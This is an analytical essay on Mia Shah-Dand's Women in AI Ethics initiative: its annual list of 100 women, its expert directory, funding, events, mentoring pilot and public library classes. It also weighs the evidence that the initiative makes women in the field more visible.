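# Mia Shah-Dand's Women in AI Ethics: its expert directory, community programmes and visibility work

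## What Women in AI Ethics is and why it was founded

Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) is an initiative that promotes women and non-binary people who work on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Mia Shah-Dand, who also goes by Mia Dand, started it in the United States in 2018 with a published list of 100 names. It has since added events, a free online directory of experts, a mentoring programme, classes in public libraries and an effort to add women in the field to Wikipedia. Women in AI (WAI) is a separate organisation. People who wanted to join WAI had been writing to Shah-Dand, so in September 2023 she explained the difference in a post, Women in AI Ethics' *Reminder! “E” is what really matters*. The "E" matters to her because she sees diversity and ethics as one problem and believes that AI made without diverse people cannot be ethical.

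AI ethics is a loosely defined field concerned with the harm AI systems can do and the duties of the people who build and use them. When Lighthouse3, Shah-Dand's firm, published the first list, she used the term for topics ranging from racial and gender bias in algorithms to whether robots should have rights. Lighthouse3's *About the Open directory of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™*, an early description of WAIE, later divided the subject into six areas: the safety of commercial systems, digital and physical safety (such as deepfakes and autonomous weapons), fairness and accountability, privacy and data rights, the effect of automation on people's roles and relationships, and wider social and environmental effects. Under a definition this broad, a lawyer or an anthropologist can be a specialist as readily as an engineer.

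Shah-Dand is chief executive of Lighthouse3, a research and advisory firm in Oakland, California, that advises large organisations on adopting AI and other new technologies responsibly, according to Carnegie Council's biography, *Mia Shah-Dand*. She previously worked in marketing and in technology programmes at companies such as Google, Symantec, HP and eBay. In an interview with Nordic Engineers, *Introducing Mia Dand, founder of Women in AI Ethics* (2022), she said her commitment came from the barriers she had faced as a woman of colour, an immigrant and the first in her family to earn a master's degree.

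### The founding argument

Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) starts its case from the excuse "We don't know any qualified women." Its *5 Year Impact Report* (2024) says event organisers and hiring managers give this excuse more than any other when asked about the lack of diversity in their line-ups and teams. WAIE offers no survey to support this ranking, but people outside the organisation have heard the excuse too. Corinne Cath, a researcher in the Netherlands whom WAIE named on its 2024 list, said in AlgoSoc's interview *On the importance of a more diverse and inclusive tech sector* (2024) that she still heard it "all too often" about panels, technical jobs and policy posts.

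WAIE answers the excuse by showing that such women exist. Its 2018 list named a hundred of them, each with a Twitter handle or web page, so an organiser who could have contacted any of them can't easily claim to know of nobody. How much more the list proves depends on the job. Everyone on it works mainly on AI ethics, so it settles the matter for a panel on that subject, but it is weaker evidence for a manager who needs an engineer to build a recommendation system. WAIE would reply that the word "qualified" is the problem, because the people who use it keep changing which skills and backgrounds they mean.

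If the women are there and organisers do not know them, part of the problem is who gets noticed. This puts WAIE at odds with the usual "pipeline" explanation, which holds that there are few women to hire or invite because few study science and engineering. Shah-Dand does not dispute that women are underrepresented in these fields, and cites the International Labour Organization for the claim that they are nearly half of the world's workers but only a third of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. But she argues that the focus on recruiting more women in future draws attention away from those already at work. She reports that organisers who ask WAIE for speakers tend to request the same few famous names. The industry also treats the engineer as the model expert and ranks the humanities and social sciences, where there are more women, below computer science.

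Both explanations can be true, and WAIE has no data showing how much of the gap each one accounts for. Suppose women make up a third of the people an organiser might invite. An organiser who picked six speakers at random would get an all-male panel about one time in eleven, or about one time in four if women were only a fifth of the pool. An organiser whose panels are all male year after year therefore can't blame the pool alone, so WAIE has a point about panels. Hiring is different, because if a third of the specialists are women, companies cannot all have teams that are half female until more women enter the field, however well they search.

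Shah-Dand also told Nordic Engineers that every failure of AI, from flawed image recognition to biased hiring software, can be traced back to a lack of diversity in the teams behind it. This claim is too strong, and the argument about recognition does not need it. A diverse team can still work with bad data or under an unrealistic deadline, and in the same interview she said that any technology built purely to maximise revenue will do harm, which is a different cause. The weaker claim that people from similar backgrounds are likely to miss the same problems is plausible and enough for her purposes.

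Cath thinks the list makes the excuse much harder to use. She also thinks better pipelines and recruitment will not be enough unless organisations name and undo the biases in their own structures. She was still hearing the excuse in January 2024, more than five years after the first list, which suggests that supplying names does not make people look at them.

The argument seems to have taken its present form after the list was published. Shah-Dand did not mention technology leaders' excuse that they could not find women to hire in her 2018 post. She presented the list as a follow-up to a shorter one, "12 Amazing Women in AI Ethics to Follow in 2018", which some readers had criticised for leaving deserving people out. The account in which she set out to rebut the excuse appears in Northeastern University's *Tina Eliassi-Rad Was Named One of the 100 Most Brilliant Women*, a notice about a computer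 scientist on a later list, and in her own 2023 post. She may well have had both reasons, but the list began as a correction to the earlier one.

### The 100 list

The "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics" list came out in October 2018. Shah-Dand compiled it with help from several women in the field, who nominated their peers, and women could also nominate themselves. A candidate only had to identify as a woman, work mainly on the ethics of AI and actively promote the cause. Shah-Dand wrote at the time that the list was by no means complete. Some of the women on it, such as Fei-Fei Li and Cynthia Dwork, were already among the most prominent computer scientists in the world.

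Later editions lean further towards people whom few outsiders know. For 2025, Women in AI Ethics set these criteria:

- The candidate identifies as a woman (WAIE states that this includes trans women).
- She focuses mainly on ethical or responsible AI, in at least one of the six areas.
- She actively promotes both responsible AI and diversity, in her own capacity or within an organisation.
- Priority goes to people from groups that are underrepresented in technology, whether by race, sexuality, disability, age over 40, migration, religion, poverty or living outside the United States.

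The priority rule and the requirement that candidates promote diversity were both added after 2018. On a strict reading of the 2025 criteria, a woman who does excellent technical work on fairness but takes no part in diversity efforts could not qualify for the list, though she could have in 2018.

A committee chooses the list once a year, and its members cannot be on it. Nominations for 2025 closed on 24 December 2024, the committee had from 1 to 25 January to review them, and WAIE planned to announce the result on 30 January. There were 800 nominations, according to Hausfeld's *Giulia Trojano recognised in the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™ 2025*, a law firm's notice about one of its own lawyers. If the eight committee members divided these equally and only one person read each nomination, each member would have had 100 to review, which left little time to judge work in six areas and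 several languages.

WAIE has tried to make entry easy. When it introduced the committee for its 2024 list, it said that it charges no fee, asks for no references and ignores follower counts, and that committee members use translation tools to read work in other languages. The committee chose from a shortlist of 600 entries in the directory. Nearly 40% of the women it picked came from non-Western countries (13% from Africa), almost 45% identified as Black or as women of colour, and 22% were over 40. WAIE aims for that kind of spread, so little can be inferred from these percentages about who works in the field.

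It also tries to find 100 new names each year. It mostly succeeds, though Karina Vold and Kay Firth-Butterfield were on both the first list and the one for 2022. Some honourees later help choose others. Hessie Jones, listed in 2018, and Chhavi Chauhan, listed for 2022, both sat on the 2024 and 2025 selection committees. This breaks no rule, and former honourees presumably know the field, but it means a fairly small group decides who counts as overlooked.

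WAIE is candid about the weaknesses of the format. Its impact report concedes that lists are hard to compile, prone to self-selection and out of date as soon as they appear. Self-selection is the serious one. An initiative that looks for overlooked people and relies on nominations will mostly hear from those who have heard of it, or whose friends have, and the most isolated experts are the least likely to be among them.

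Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) does not appear to have published a list for 2026. In January 2026 its website menu showed editions from 2019 to 2025. That alone is weak evidence, because the 2025 list was not due until the end of a January. But in May 2026 the home page still described the list as annual and mentioned no new edition. The investment firm Flybridge published a list called "100 Women in AI" in 2026, which is easy to mistake for WAIE's but covers women in AI generally (*Announcing the 2026 100 Women in AI*, 2026).

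### Who runs it and who pays

WAIE is, strictly speaking, a project of a non-profit, though Shah-Dand has called it a global non-profit. It has no charitable status of its own, so Social Good Fund, a registered charity in California, acts as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money on its behalf. Donors can then deduct their gifts from tax, and WAIE does not have to set up and run a charity. InfluenceWatch's *Social Good Fund*, published by a conservative watchdog, puts the sponsor's 2023 revenue at $79 million, but the sponsor has many such projects and WAIE's share cannot be worked out from the total. WAIE names its funders in the impact report but gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot tell whether it runs on thousands of dollars a year or hundreds of thousands.

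Lighthouse3, donations and ticket sales funded WAIE in its early years. The firm and the initiative were hard to tell apart at the time. Lighthouse3's *WOMEN IN AI ETHICS ANNUAL EVENT 2020* called WAIE "a global initiative by Lighthouse3", and the firm's name was still in the copyright line of WAIE's website in January 2026. Lighthouse3 sells advice on responsible AI, so it presumably gains some standing from running a well-known list of experts in the field, but it also funded WAIE when few others would.

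The Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay's founder, co-sponsored the summit on 2 December 2021 at which Women in AI Ethics (WAIE) announced its 2022 list. In August 2022 they also backed a campaign of career stories. WAIE's timeline dates its first foundation support, from the same two funders, to 2022, which is either slightly late or leaves out event sponsorship. The other institutional funders up to 2023 were Microsoft, the Mozilla Foundation and two AI software companies, Dataiku and Fiddler AI. There were also 22 smaller donors, five of them current or former members of WAIE's advisory board.

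Microsoft's funding is awkward for WAIE because Shah-Dand complained in the 2022 interview that technology companies and the researchers they fund control the popular story about AI. Nothing suggests that Microsoft influenced what WAIE published or whom it chose. But without knowing how much Microsoft gave, it is impossible to say how much WAIE would lose by offending the company.

Volunteers do most of the work. WAIE thanks more than sixty volunteers and supporters by name in its impact report, but it gives their hours as an infinity sign, which doesn't help in working out what the programmes cost. The page listed in the contents as "Board and Staff" names only the founder and a board of advisers. In December 2025 WAIE listed eight advisers, each responsible for a field, such as Merve Hickok for policy and Teemu Roos, a professor at the University of Helsinki, for education. Seven of the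 eight, together with Shah-Dand, had made up the selection committee for the 2025 list, so the advisers also do much of the work.

This is the background to Women in AI Ethics' *I am giving up*, an April Fools' post from 2024 in which Shah-Dand jokingly announced that she was stepping down and would hand WAIE to "a well-rested cis white man". Her ideal candidate would have a prestigious affiliation and a gift for harmless soundbites, while experience of the problems at issue was optional. The selection would take place behind closed doors, and an AI agent would deal with any concerns. Readers can easily mistake the post for a real resignation, but a postscript wishes everyone a happy April 1.

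The grievances in it were evidently real. She wrote of years of unpaid work and cancelled family holidays, of men whose connections let them raise money without effort, and of critics who had responded to WAIE's openness by demanding more. About six months earlier, she had made the point about money in earnest, describing how women and non-binary experts in AI ethics struggled to get funding and support.

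Shah-Dand still leads WAIE, which has announced no successor. She signed the impact report as founder in May 2024 and sat on the committee that chose the 2025 list.

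## The directory and the question of who counts as an expert

The directory grew out of the 100 list. When Lighthouse3 published the first list in 2018, Shah-Dand ended the post with a form where readers could name anyone she had missed, so that she could keep adding to a "master list". The directory can include the people left out by the annual limit of 100, and recruiters can search it at any time.

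WAIE's own pages give different dates for when it opened. In its announcement of regional organisers for 2020, Lighthouse3 dated the launch to late 2019, but the timeline in Women in AI Ethics' impact report lists it under 2020. The earlier date is more likely to be right, since the firm seems to have written the announcement within months of the launch and the timeline dates from 2024.

### How the directory works

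The directory is free to use and covers women and non-binary people who work on AI ethics. In *Meet the Women Behind the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics™ Summit* (2020), Shah-Dand invited readers to nominate themselves or a peer. One of the organisers profiled there, Yadira Sanchez, is a computational social scientist from Mexico who works in Britain. She responded to Shah-Dand's call on Twitter for Black women in AI ethics by nominating her thesis supervisor, Pamela Ugwudike, who studies AI in criminal justice. Shah-Dand then asked Sanchez to join the organising group. Ugwudike has also spoken at a WAIE event.

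According to Lighthouse3, people can e-mail WAIE with the subject line "Revision" to correct an entry or "Opt out" to leave the directory. The opt-out suggests that a colleague can get someone listed before she has agreed. This helps WAIE reach people too modest to nominate themselves. But some women in this field have faced harassment over their work, and they may not want a stranger to publish their details without asking first. Entries will also go out of date unless people remember to send corrections.

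Lighthouse3 does not say which details a directory entry contains or how a recruiter can filter the results. WAIE's published lists give a name and, usually, a Twitter handle or web page, which is enough to contact someone but not to choose between two people. A larger directory called gage, for women and gender-diverse people in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine, has a better-documented search. *Assessing gage* (2021) explains that members must give a name, e-mail address, title and location, and can add keywords. Visitors can search without a login by discipline, place, identity or the kind of help they want, such as a panellist or interviewee. An organiser looking for a privacy lawyer in Nairobi to join a panel would need most of those filters.

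A committee decides who receives the honour of a place on the 100 list. WAIE describes no such committee for the directory, so an entry shows little more than that someone thought the person belonged there. The committee has drawn on the directory to compile the list, and the two are easy to confuse. McGill University's *AI Ethics in the Spotlight*, a 2025 notice about one of its professors, described the annual list as available as a free online directory, and Lighthouse3 itself used the title "Open directory of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics". An organiser who treats a directory entry as proof of expertise may therefore be relying on vetting that never took place.

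By 2023 the directory had more than 900 entries, and WAIE does not appear to have published a later total. That is a respectable size for such a narrow field. Sourcelist, a register of women in technology policy started by scholars associated with the Brookings Institution, had about 650 names when Wulf surveyed similar projects in *Yes, Women Also Know* (2019). WAIE does not break its total down by country or profession, and the "100% Global Representation" it prints next to the 900 can't be a measurement.

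The directory has also become hard to find. In April 2026 it was missing from the site menu on Women in AI Ethics' *Artificial Intelligence*, a page of blog posts. In May the organisation's home page described the annual list, the library classes and the expert talks but not the directory. The directory may still be online, but a recruiter who didn't already know about it would probably not find it when visiting the site.

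### Six areas and a broad idea of expertise

The six areas into which WAIE divides AI ethics cover the following:

- **Fairness and accountability:** making models transparent, explainable and fair, so that they do not amplify the biases of the people who made them.
- **Privacy and data:** how companies and governments collect data, whether people consented to its being shared, and how well it is protected from misuse.
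- **Roles and rights:** what happens to people's jobs, rights and relationships as automated and human-like systems replace them.
- **Digital and physical safety:** protection from deepfakes, bots, autonomous weapons and AI connected to biology or the brain.
- **Commercial and systems safety:** rules and guidance for building commercial autonomous systems and artificial agents.
- **Society and sustainability:** access to AI for marginalised groups, its environmental impact and policy in the public interest.

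The areas overlap on purpose. Lighthouse3 gives the example of automation, where someone has to consider both the ethics of the system and the displaced workers who will need new skills. An expert may therefore belong in several areas, and a recruiter who searches only one could miss her.

WAIE's idea of expertise follows from this definition. If the field includes surveillance, unemployment and war, then a human rights lawyer or a labour organiser knows things about it that most engineers do not. Speakers at WAIE's events have included philosophers, anthropologists, artists, doctors and advocates for sex workers' rights. In January 2024, WAIE's advisory board rejected the view that AI ethics is a technological problem for experts with "the right pedigree and elite credentials".

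Buse Çetin, an AI policy researcher who made the list for 2020, is the kind of person the directory is meant to help. She told WAIE that she had not expected to be chosen, since she had no PhD, title, long experience or Twitter following, and that the other women on the list were people she would cite in her own research. A search that started with professors might have missed someone with her background.

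Credentials can be an unfair measure, but a stranger can still learn something from them. An organiser who finds two unfamiliar names in the directory has no easy way to compare them and may well fall back on the university or job title, which is the habit WAIE wants to break. Links to each person's papers, court cases or campaigns would help. The breadth of the field makes comparison harder, because a campaigner who has stopped a city from buying facial recognition may be the best speaker on policing but unable to help test a credit-scoring model.

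WAIE also considers conduct. The board wrote its January 2024 statement after the media took an interest in the alleged personal actions of a woman on an earlier list. It said that WAIE chooses people based on the public information available when they are nominated, and reconsiders if their words or actions no longer fit the community's values. This is reasonable for an organisation that can't investigate anyone's private life. But the board did not say which values it meant or who would decide, and removing a woman from the list would not necessarily mean she had become less of an expert.

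### AI safety researchers

AI safety is a good test of how broad WAIE's definition is. Its researchers try to ensure that AI systems, including ones far more capable than people, do what their developers and users intend. Some of them have argued with AI ethicists over whether possible future catastrophes or present harms deserve more attention. None of the six areas mentions loss of control over AI, though commercial and systems safety includes making artificial agents "ethical and safe".

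WAIE has recognised safety researchers anyway. Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, was on the first list in 2018, as were Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who are known for their work on bias. The criteria at the time included a focus on ethics as it related to "robots and other artificial beings/systems", which suits safety research quite well. Just before the list of names, Shah-Dand called for faster progress towards "safe, beneficial AI".

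The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, used almost the same words when Caroline Jeanmaire, a member of its staff, made the list for 2021. In *Caroline Jeanmaire Recognized in 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics List* (2020), CHAI thanked her for her dedication to making AI "safe and beneficial for all". Her selection shows that WAIE was open to people from a safety organisation, but she was director of strategic research and partnerships, so Krakovna's selection is better evidence of how WAIE regards technical work. WAIE also named Rachel Freedman, another safety researcher, as a "rising star" for 2022.

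Three names out of several hundred show that working on safety does not rule anyone out, but they are too few to show that WAIE looks for safety researchers. All three were chosen before the AI boom that followed ChatGPT. The list now also requires its members to promote diversity, so a safety researcher who does only technical work may find it easier to get into the directory.

### Filling the geographical gaps

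Who gets into the directory depends heavily on where WAIE has contacts. Lighthouse3 acknowledged that the United States and Europe dominated the 2020 list. More than half the names were new, and they included Vidushi Marda and Aparna Ashok from India, Fatmah Baothman from the Middle East and Bec Johnson from Australia and New Zealand. Lighthouse3 also mentioned specialists on East Asia who lived in Europe, which is a less convincing way to represent a region.

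WAIE responded by appointing regional chapter leaders. Their job was to nominate women from their regions for the directory, publicise WAIE, hold regular events and pass on local news about AI ethics. Each served for six months and could renew every January and July.

Lighthouse3 had named Africa, Australia and Asia as the critical gaps, but only two of the first eight leaders, those in Japan and India, were in these regions. Five were in Europe (Ireland, Spain, the United Kingdom, France and Germany) and one was on the East Coast of the United States. A later roster of 11 people, which mixes chapter leaders with other organisers, included two in Australia but still nobody in Africa, although Sinit Zeru, whom WAIE listed under Africa, sat on its advisory board. Presumably, WAIE appointed the volunteers it could find, and they were easiest to find where it was already known.

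The partnership with the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) had a similar limitation. *FCAI and Women in AI Ethics team up*, a notice from the Helsinki research institute HIIT, said the partnership would bring more people from the Nordic region into the directory, which would also give them a chance of making the 100 list. The partners planned joint workshops, and mentoring for FCAI's staff and students. WAIE's impact report places the partnership in 2021 in its timeline, but its link to the announcement carries the date 28 June 2022.

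Teemu Roos was FCAI's contact for the project and already a member of WAIE's board, which probably explains why the partner was Finnish. The Nordic countries were hardly the directory's largest gap; several Finns, including Meeri Haataja, had been on the first list. WAIE has not published the number of Nordic entries before and after the partnership, so it is unclear how many people it added.

The African share of the 2024 list suggests some progress since 2020, because the committee needed African candidates to choose from. It does not show how many of the directory's 900 people live in Africa.

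### Whether organisers and recruiters use such directories

A directory has no effect if nobody searches it, however many entries it has. WAIE has published no figures on searches, contacts or invitations, so the best available guide is gage, which did ask its members about this.

The Gage directory began in January 2018 as Request a Woman Scientist, a project of the volunteer group 500 Women Scientists. One of its founders, Katarzyna Nowak, recounted in Scientific American's *How to Find a Woman Scientist* that she had been fuming at an all-male, all-white panel of five. About 2,500 women joined in the first week. Within a few weeks, a journalist had used the directory to find a source for an article on bacterial immune systems, and a rural school in New Zealand had arranged a video call about building a lizard garden.

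The survey two years later was less encouraging. Between January and March 2020, a research firm working for 500 Women Scientists surveyed the roughly 12,000 members and received 704 replies (6%). Of those who replied, 115 (16%) had heard from someone through the directory, 70% of them only once. The directory met expectations for 24%, while 29% said it fell short and 47% were neutral.

The breakdown of who got in touch matters more for WAIE, which built its directory for recruiters and for organisers of conferences, meetings and panels. Organisers made only 8% of the contacts (11), and recruiters did not have a category of their own. Journalists and others in the media made 43%, and school teachers 15%.

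If the rates in gage's survey applied to WAIE, about 144 of its 900 entrants would have been contacted, roughly 100 of them just once. Event organisers would account for about 14 contacts. These figures may be too high, because members who had been contacted had more reason to answer the survey. At the extreme, if nobody outside the 115 respondents had been contacted, gage's rate would fall to about 1%, which would equal nine people in WAIE's directory.

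WAIE might do better than gage for several reasons. Its field is much smaller, so each person listed competes with fewer others for attention, and demand for people who can talk about AI has grown enormously since early 2020. The annual list also gives WAIE publicity that gage lacked. Contacts are easy to undercount too, since a recruiter who finds a woman in the directory may write to her on LinkedIn without mentioning it. But gage had foundation funding and a professionally built search tool, and WAIE's website no longer points visitors to its directory. Nobody has measured the effects of these differences, so it is unclear which directory should be expected to do better overall.

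Gage's members attributed the low numbers to the directory's poor visibility. One in five survey comments concerned visibility, and one member called it "the core issue" that journalists, teachers and organisers had to know the site existed. In 2020 gage had 7,682 new visitors, fewer than the number of scientists listed on it, and some of those visitors were probably members. A third of the members who answered the survey had searched the directory themselves, mostly for colleagues in their own field or area. The outside users the researchers interviewed said they usually found experts through word of mouth, their own networks or Google. Those habits put a directory at a disadvantage, because asking a friend is quicker than searching it.

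When Wulf wrote about other directories in 2019, the evidence that they worked was only anecdotal. She had co-founded one, Women Also Know History, and regularly heard of historians who had received invitations through it. Susan Hennessey of Sourcelist thought the main problem was lack of effort, since few people were trying to exclude women. When organisers complained to her that they had asked two women and both had said no, she told them to ask three or four more. A directory makes that easy, but only if the organiser is willing to keep asking.

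More contacts would not always be good for the women listed, either. *Assessing gage* warns that a directory can add to the unpaid service work that women in science already do more of than men, and members asked for advice on when to request payment. A simple count of contacts would treat a recruiter's job offer the same as a fifth request to speak for free, though the request may not be worth having.

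Shah-Dand wrote in the impact report that the media and lawmakers were inviting a growing number of women to share their expertise. That may well be true, but demand for AI experts of every kind was rising at the time, so crediting the directory would require better evidence. WAIE could easily collect some by asking its entrants who had contacted them and what came of it. Even at gage's response rate, surveying 900 entrants would produce 54 replies.

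## Building a community: events, mentoring and library classes

People also find experts by word of mouth, so WAIE has good reason to bring people together as well as list them in a directory. WAIE calls itself a global community, but its community activities serve different groups. Events let specialists meet and hear one another, mentoring gives newcomers an experienced adviser, and library classes are for members of the public, most of whom will never work on AI.

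### The first gatherings

The first meeting to follow Shah-Dand's 100 list seems to have been someone else's idea. On 19 December 2018, seven weeks after she published the list, about 25 women who worked on AI ethics at technology companies and non-profits met for a day. Danielle Cass of the software company Workday had suggested the meeting and recruited many of the others, according to Salesforce's *Inaugural Women in AI Ethics Summit*, a participant's account. In it, the participant thanks Shah-Dand for making people aware of women in the field. The women swapped practical ideas, such as rewarding employees when a company cancels a project over its effects on society. One said that being the only person in her company working on these issues could feel isolating, and that she now had a community to turn to, which is probably the best argument for such meetings. Cass later spoke at a WAIE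 event.

WAIE says it held its first gatherings in 2019, at Oxford and in Silicon Valley. The Silicon Valley gathering was presumably the evening event that Lighthouse3 advertised for 21 August at Microsoft's San Francisco office, with half an hour of drinks followed by a talk and a panel. It was open to any woman interested in ethical AI, and to male and non-binary allies.

The Oxford conference followed on 16 September. It was inspired by Shah-Dand's list and organised by ORBIT, a British group that promotes responsible research in computing. The University of Oxford's *100+ Brilliant Women in AI & Ethics* (2019) says the organisers added the plus sign because they wanted the group to keep growing. Shah-Dand spoke there, as did the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the novelist Jeanette Winterson. The 5Rights Foundation's *Women in AI making technology work for society* reports that Beeban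 Kidron, who founded a children's rights charity, argued that companies should design autonomous systems with children's rights and needs in mind. Other people had now organised two meetings around the list within a year, which is better evidence of interest in it than an event Shah-Dand arranged herself.

### The 2020 summits and Timnit Gebru

The pandemic moved WAIE's events online. Its annual event on 27 August 2020 ran for 12 hours, and Microsoft hosted the evening sessions. Lighthouse3 said that WAIE's own events team had consulted the directory for speakers who knew one of the six areas and also represented or advocated for an underrepresented group.

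The anthropologist Mary L. Gray was there to discuss the badly paid workers whose hidden labour makes AI seem "smart". Dina Machuve, a researcher in Tanzania, was to describe her work with poultry farmers. Microsoft's Harmony Mabrey ran a two-hour workshop on harms modelling, in which the people building a product try to predict whom it could hurt and then change the design. Most sessions lasted 10 to 45 minutes, and the organisers left out audience questions to fit in more speakers. They set up an online space where people could talk afterwards with speakers who agreed to stay. The packed programme let more women speak, but attendees who only listened to the talks would not have met many peers.

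Shah-Dand's conversation with Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's Ethical AI team, was more personal. Rebekah Tweed described it for Lighthouse3. Gebru said she no longer believed in allies, only in acts of allyship, and that the most important was to reflect on one's own behaviour without getting defensive. She also talked about Gender Shades, her study with Joy Buolamwini of racial bias in facial analysis software. Buolamwini had cared less about the paper than about its effect, so she built a website, testified before Congress, created art exhibitions and performed spoken word about the findings. Gebru thought this was how to make an impact. She asked the audience to be happy when others received recognition and to support anyone who was being targeted.

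Three months later Gebru needed that support herself. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Google forced her out on 2 December 2020 after a long disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. WAIE's next summit began the following day. The advance programme (Women in AI Ethics, 2020) does not mention Gebru, but Shah-Dand published a post called "We Stand With Timnit", in which she said that when planning the summit she had never imagined they would be talking about the firing.

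The programme happened to suit the occasion. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped organise a mass walkout at Google, was due to talk about challenging the power of technology companies, and Alex Hanna, a researcher in Google's Ethical AI group, was on a panel about gender and AI. WAIE had also promised a "sponsor-free" event, so the speakers did not have to worry about embarrassing one. By 15 December more than 6,900 people had signed a petition against Gebru's dismissal. WAIE was only one of many groups that objected, but many of Gebru's peers were already due to meet at its event the next morning.

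The rest of the three days was less confrontational. Participants could make art with machine learning, discuss computer-generated poetry or join a workshop on Indigenous ethics for AI, with breaks for yoga, bhangra and hula.

### Accountability, careers and start-ups

WAIE did not keep to the sponsor-free rule for its next summit, which the Mozilla Foundation sponsored. The summit, on 25 May 2021, was about tools for building AI responsibly. Women in AI Ethics' *Rethink AI* also invited people to look at the summit for meaningful jobs "in a non-toxic environment".

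The summit on 2 December 2021 came exactly a year after Gebru's dismissal, and she returned to introduce her new research institute, which she meant to be independent of technology companies. The other sessions covered different ways of holding such companies to account, as Women in AI Ethics (2021) announced:

- **Lawsuits:** Cori Crider, co-founder of the British group Foxglove, on whether going to court works against large technology companies.
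- **Oversight boards:** Julie Owono, a member of Facebook's board, on how useful such bodies are and what limits them.
- **Whistleblowing:** Ifeoma Ozoma, who had broken a non-disclosure agreement to describe wage discrimination and retaliation, and who helped bring about a California law restricting such agreements.
- **Campaigns against surveillance:** two civil liberties groups on facial recognition and predictive policing, and Savannah Sly on how biased algorithms target sex workers.

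This programme was well chosen because it covered which methods work and where they fail. But lawsuits and oversight boards had only 20 minutes each on the agenda (Women in AI Ethics, 2021). The whole summit lasted four hours, a third as long as the August 2020 event.

In June 2022 WAIE held an event on careers and funding. Recruiters from Pinterest and Roblox were there to advise people looking for a first job in responsible AI, and Jodi Masters-Gonzales presented independent auditing of AI systems as a new line of work, including for people without technical training. Founders and investors discussed how to finance a start-up. The event offered more direct help with finding work than any other WAIE event, but WAIE has not reported whether any attendees found a job or an investor.

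In-person events resumed with a summit in New York on 1 December 2023, which marked WAIE's fifth anniversary. Women in AI Ethics' *Annual Summit* gives its theme as the "AI divide", the risk that vulnerable communities miss out on the benefits of AI. The summit probably included a panel on women's exclusion from technology jobs and the loss of other jobs to automation, since the times in Women in AI Ethics' *Bridging the AI divide* fit the summit's schedule.

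On 26 March 2024 Shah-Dand hosted Yvette Clarke, a member of Congress from Brooklyn, to discuss the need for laws against the harm that deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation do to women and to democracy. Clarke could introduce such a bill herself. WAIE has not described any legislation that came out of the conversation, though it would be hard to trace a bill to a single talk.

The Responsible AI Ecosystem Summit on 24 October 2024 was more commercial. WAIE held it at the Canadian consulate in New York for founders, funders, researchers and corporate leaders, according to Women in AI Ethics' *Responsible AI Ecosystem Summit*. The speakers listed in Altitude Accelerator's *Responsible AI Ecosystem Summit* (2024) included Patricia Thaine of Private AI and Jurgita Miseviciute of Proton, who were to discuss technology that protects personal data. Speakers from Mila, an AI research institute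 in Quebec, and the engineers' association IEEE were to discuss alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Two of the four topics were Canadian support for start-ups and funding for diverse founders. In Altitude Accelerator's *The Inaugural Responsible AI Ecosystem Summit Paves a Pathway*, Shah-Dand argued that a thriving responsible AI sector would lead to economic growth that includes everyone.

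This is very different from the 2021 summit, where speakers discussed suing technology companies. The change makes some sense, since founders who build privacy tools give organisations better products to buy and less reason to complain. But an organisation that courts funders and companies may invite fewer of their critics. WAIE had not dropped its earlier concerns, and a week later it scheduled a session on AI, disinformation and democracy.

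### The mentoring pilot

Lighthouse3 launched WAIE's mentoring programme in spring 2020 in response to the pandemic. Women already did most of the world's unpaid care work, and those who could work from home now had to teach their children as well. Lighthouse3 added that transgender and non-binary people had twice the general unemployment rate. WAIE also saw a danger for AI ethics itself. Employers gain power when jobs are scarce, and their staff are presumably less willing to object to a harmful product. A mentor may help someone stay in the field until the job market recovers.

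Lighthouse3 told its newsletter readers that mentors and mentees signed up through the same online form, but it did not explain how the organisers matched them. Merve Hickok, who later became a WAIE adviser, offered to take two mentees. WAIE found that mentees without a technical background valued advice from mentors like themselves, which suggests that at least some pairs had similar careers.

The programme had more than 100 participants in 23 countries by August 2020 and eventually more than 130. WAIE names 28 mentors. If the total includes them, each mentor had between three and four mentees on average, which is a lot for volunteers during a pandemic. The list may be incomplete, though, because it leaves out Safiya Noble, a well-known scholar of search engines, whom Lighthouse3 had advertised as a mentor at the launch.

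Women in AI Ethics learned that many participants had lost jobs, internships or academic opportunities because of the pandemic, and that some had found the mentoring at their university or employer inadequate. Students liked getting advice on research projects, and academics found it useful to hear how industry works. Some mentees wanted to become mentors.

Chhavi Chauhan, who works on AI ethics in healthcare, had mentored others for years without having a dedicated mentor herself. In 2020 she told Shah-Dand's organising team that she was working with her WAIE mentor on several projects and had guided three mentees "in various cohorts". She then volunteered at the annual event, joined the organising group and became an adviser. The programme clearly led to new work for her, though someone with that much energy might have found collaborators anyway.

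Chauhan mentions cohorts, so there was more than one round in 2020. The international programme does not seem to have lasted much longer, because WAIE reports a total of 130 mentoring participants for 2018 to 2023, the same figure as for the pilot. If later rounds took place, or if the Finnish partnership produced the mentoring it had planned, WAIE did not count their participants. The impact report does not mention the other half of the pilot, paid short-term placements called externships, which may never have started.

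Women in AI Ethics' *A Day in the Life of* (2023) describes a much smaller scheme that WAIE introduced later, in which newcomers could follow an AI expert through one working day. It was open only to university and college students in New York from marginalised communities, and each placement depended on funding and a willing host. The only date listed was for a visit to the United Nations headquarters in October 2023. A day of shadowing can show a student what an AI policy job involves, but it cannot replace a mentor who knows her and can advise her when she applies for such a job.

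### AI for Communities

In 2023 WAIE began teaching free online classes, called "AI for Communities", with the public libraries of Brooklyn and San Mateo, California. It reasoned that reliable information about AI often costs money while hype is free. Shah-Dand also presented the classes as an alternative to coding camps, which she considers reductive. Most people will never build an AI system, but many will have to decide whether to trust one with their medical questions or their children's photos, and a coding course is an indirect way to prepare for that.

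The classes covered algorithms, generative AI and safety tools. Participants learned who had built today's technology, what AI and machine learning can and can't do, and how to protect their privacy and security. They also received practical guidance on dealing with AI at work, at home and at school, and an introduction to how governments regulate it or fail to do so. The teachers tried to choose examples for people with different levels of knowledge. One participant, who described their understanding as "luddite", thanked the presenter for breaking the concepts down.

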